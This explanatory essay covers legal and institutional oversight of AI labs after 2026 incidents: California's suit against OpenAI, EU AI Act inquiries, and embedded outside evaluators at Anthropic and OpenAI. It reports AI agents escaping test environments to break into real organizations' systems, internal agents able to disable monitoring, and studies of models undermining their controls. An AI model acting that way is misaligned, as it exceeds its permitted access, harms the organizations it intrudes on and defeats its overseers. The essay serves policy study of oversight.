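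The state can do more under the older laws than under SB 53. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, while an unfair competition suit can lead to a court order. In such a suit, the state also doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or that a particular sentence in a framework was binding. A public nuisance claim is riskier. California cities and counties used one against lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but a state judge rejected a similar claim against opioid makers in 2021.

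According to the complaint, OpenAI also broke its own internal policies and admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been trivial, but Bonta says he cannot tell which, because OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigation.

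OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Other labs, including Anthropic, have also had models get into outside systems. That could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI told the public its tests were under control. The state's claims are still only allegations, and OpenAI has not yet had the chance to contest them at trial.

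The case could end in something like a consent decree, with court-ordered safeguards, regular reports and an outside monitor whom OpenAI could not dismiss. Unlike under SB 53, OpenAI would not write its obligations alone.

### The Commission's first cases

European regulators are acting on the same summer's events. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the report, they concern the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three organizations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

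Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

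Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies can argue that their agents escaped during tests. The Commission can reply that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that the Act's preamble calls for safety measures throughout a model's life. An attack on a real company's servers looks like a real-world event, though the tests were meant to stay in the lab.

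If the companies win this argument, the Act will protect Europeans from models on sale but not from stronger ones still in testing. SB 53 is broader in this respect, since a company's framework must cover the models it uses internally, including any that get around the company's oversight.

The companies may also have a defense based on timing, because the incidents happened in July, when the Act's duties already applied but the Commission could not yet issue fines.

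### Objections to binding rules

Opponents of state laws argue that dozens of different rulebooks would slow American companies down. A White House executive order aims to limit such laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reports. New York's decision to copy most of California's text weakens the opponents' argument, because a company can largely meet both laws with one framework. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

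The federal government could still override the states' laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a November 2025 letter in which a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to do so. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A single federal standard would be simpler for companies, but if the state laws were overridden and not replaced, developers would go back to enforcing their own rules.

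A harder problem is that punishing companies may discourage them from looking for their own failures. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's admissions, including the 80 incidents, and he also cited the company's October report that internal agents could disable monitoring. Another developer's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to investigate less thoroughly or write less down. Whistleblower protection reduces this danger, and smaller penalties for companies that report promptly would too. Neither state's law explicitly reduces penalties for prompt reporting, although penalties depend on how severe the violation is.

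AI also changes faster than legislators can write laws. For instance, a company could train a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay below the 10²⁶ threshold. To keep the law current, California will have its technology department recommend updated definitions every year, starting in 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### Licensed verifiers

A federal bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have licensed verifiers check AI developers. It resembles Hadfield and Clark's proposal for competing private bodies licensed by the government. The bill is meant to address a practical weakness of the state laws, since an attorney general's office has few people who can judge a test for biological weapons or a claim that a model can't escape.

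A government could also revoke the license of a verifier who approves careless work, a threat that auditors under the 2026 White House accord don't face. Much would still depend on whether developers could choose their own verifier. If they could, licensing would deter careless approvals only if verifiers feared losing their license more than losing a client.

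## METR and other outside evaluators inside AI companies

Licensed verifiers are still a proposal, so outside evaluators now work inside AI companies only with the companies' permission. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff-like access to six people from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In November OpenAI made narrower agreements with four organizations.

Outside testing used to be much weaker. METR did early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, but *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says METR did not audit them. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out as they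 work. But the companies still decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

The Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for going further. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside testers often received only a finished model, shortly before release, so they could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo Research does this kind of testing and would gain from more of it, but its argument fits what happened in July.

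### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced the arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic, as EconoTimes also reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

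METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

METR avoids most of the financial bias common in auditing by relying on donations and refusing payment from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free use of their models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments adopt AI and so benefits when customers trust AI. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion over five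 years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic also acknowledges there that nobody has yet set standards for evaluators' access or settled how to fund evaluators.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations:

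- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
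- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI says it can share model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems when an evaluation needs them. But the four organizations have much less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions of any non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most serious restriction, because outsiders have the least other information about a model before its release.

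Transluce has some protection. It can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and it will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It expects broader access for a follow-up in early 2027.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in, but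 concluded that the program did not meet Altman's promise.

### Compared with a court monitor

| | Court monitor | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The judge | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The city, through the court | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and an office | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and an office |
| Who can end it | The judge | Anthropic, since no law requires it | It runs for six weeks; OpenAI must agree to any more |
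| Access | Police files and databases, by court order if necessary | Internal tools and staff, much as for Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Right to publish | Regular public reports | Yes, with narrow redactions | Yes, with broader redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Who must act on a finding | The city | Nobody outside Anthropic can require action | Nobody outside OpenAI can require action; a board committee gets the full report |
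| If nobody acts | The judge can issue orders or hold the city in contempt | METR can say so publicly | Transluce can say so publicly |

An invited evaluator's main advantage is speed. Chicago's monitors may review use-of-force cases that are nearly two years old, while METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report in October. AI models change so quickly that a two-year-old finding would be almost useless.

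A second advantage is that some evaluators can look into anything within their assignment, whereas a monitor works through the paragraphs of a decree. But a city has to respond to a monitor, and if an AI company does nothing about a finding, the evaluator can only tell the public.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October review examined the hardest part of Anthropic's argument, the claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this claim by arguing that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved.

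In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

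This agreement therefore gives little reassurance about later models. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, it becomes less safe as its abilities grow, even if the company's safeguards stay the same.

Anthropic had given the reviewers the internal version of its report, and some of the examples missing from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Finding such gaps is the clearest benefit of letting evaluators see private material, and it did not require any power to punish the company.

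METR began the review before it got staff-like access, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR published its criticism without redactions. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments, including an improvement to its methodology, but kept all its conclusions.

### Nearly twice as fast

METR's next assignment showed more clearly what redactions can hide. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, and in its August report it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible.

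METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. At that speed, a year's worth of progress takes about 185 days, compared with about 183 at a doubling. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is a fair criticism. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, but it determines whether the company appears to be above or below the threshold.

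In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's own reading was more convenient for the company, because crossing the threshold would have brought stricter duties under its policy. A disagreement this small would be normal between an auditor and a company, but Anthropic still decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

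The public can't easily judge who is right. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, though three weeks earlier it had announced much narrower categories for redaction. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who thinks the race is already too fast. A company protecting its trade secrets would have the same concern, and readers can't tell which reason explains which redactions.

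METR was at least free to state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore tell how much they are taking on trust, which they couldn't when METR worked under non-disclosure agreements.

### What evaluators have changed

The best example of outside evaluation having a practical effect came before METR had staff-like access, and Anthropic found the problem itself. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that its search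 had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Evaluators also can't rely on the method police monitors use, which is to read a random sample of a few hundred files. Such a sample can be used to estimate how often officers follow a rule, but it is unlikely to include a handful of disasters. If each of the four incidents were a single transcript among 481 million, a random sample of a million would have less than a 1% chance of containing any of them. Six people therefore have to rely on automated searches, and Anthropic's first search had already missed an incident.

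Outside experts have also found specific weaknesses in companies' defenses. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and employees of METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Companies have good reason to fix such problems, because the fixes protect them and rarely delay a product.

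It is much less clear that an evaluator could persuade a company to do something expensive. METR concluded in its October and November reviews that the current risk was low, so it did not call for Anthropic to hold back a model. A few weeks later, Anthropic did postpone training its next model, but no rule connected the delay to METR's findings.

Evaluators without enforcement power may matter most as a source of evidence for the bodies that have it. METR's president testified to the US Senate in September about the Hugging Face attack. METR also advises the European AI Office, and NPR reports that METR's November findings led some people to call for new regulation.

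### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". The police cases support this, since a rookie officer in Oakland exposed the "Riders".

On October 9, six days before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

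The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak described being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Without a public record of what they shared and how, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both may be partly true, because a company can want its staff to work with an evaluator and still have good reason to punish someone who sends confidential material through the wrong channel. In two security incidents at METR in 2026, attackers stole a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they saw no sensitive information.

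The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. An OpenAI employee who is unsure what the rules allow now has a strong reason to say nothing, and the November agreements do little to reassure them. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, but that doesn't help an employee who wants to speak without the company knowing.

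Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. This keeps rumors out of the reports, but OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the most damaging information. Apollo may disclose that the company refused. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

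Whistleblower rules offer only limited help. OpenAI forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns and recognizes their right to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who go to the authorities. METR and Apollo Research are private organizations, so these protections probably don't cover conversations with them.

### Proposed standards for audits

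In January 2026, before any of these arrangements existed, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defined a serious audit as one in which outsiders use deep, secure access to non-public information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards. The 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have relevant experience but would also be among the auditors.

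The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. The paper considers this the best of existing practice and recommends it as a minimum for all the most capable AI. AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

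Their list of access includes model internals, training processes, records of the company's decisions and its allocation of computing power, and interviews with staff. METR's terms at Anthropic look like a step toward AAL-2. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, which covers only selected tests and models, looks closer to AAL-1.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and finding ways to pay auditors that don't make them dependent on their clients. They also recommend standard contract terms so that a company can't seek out a lenient auditor. OpenAI's agreements already include disclosure of conflicts and waiting periods, but each evaluator still negotiates its own access.

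The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modeled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could take away an auditor's accreditation. This would answer much of the criticism of the White House accord, which requires outside auditors without defining who is qualified. But the nonprofit could not punish AI companies that ignore a careful auditor. The paper suggests that some of the pressure on companies could come from insurers and from governments refusing to buy AI from companies without audits.

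### Would a compulsory evaluator learn less?

The best argument for companies inviting outside evaluators is that people tell an invited evaluator more than they tell an investigator. Anthropic urges its employees to speak openly to METR, which can't fine the company. California's attorney general, who can seek penalties, says OpenAI gave him little in response to his subpoenas.

This comparison is not entirely fair, because the two cases involve different companies, and OpenAI also restricts the evaluators it invited. Companies also say least during a lawsuit. Bank supervision, which Anthropic cites as a model, is a better test. Examiners work inside the largest banks and deal with their staff every day, but the banks must admit them.

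Gyges (2026) argued the opposite in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September, before Anthropic published its terms. Gyges argued that METR was too small, that its staff were too close to the people they were checking, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

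METR criticized Anthropic in the following two months, which is good evidence that these ties don't make it timid. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because so far METR has told Anthropic that its evidence was weak, not that its models were too dangerous to use. A company under commercial pressure might be far less welcoming to an evaluator who said its models were too dangerous, and other evaluators would notice if the company ended the arrangement.

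An organization can cooperate even when outside access is compulsory. Cleveland shared its police databases with its monitor for years before a judge had to order it to.
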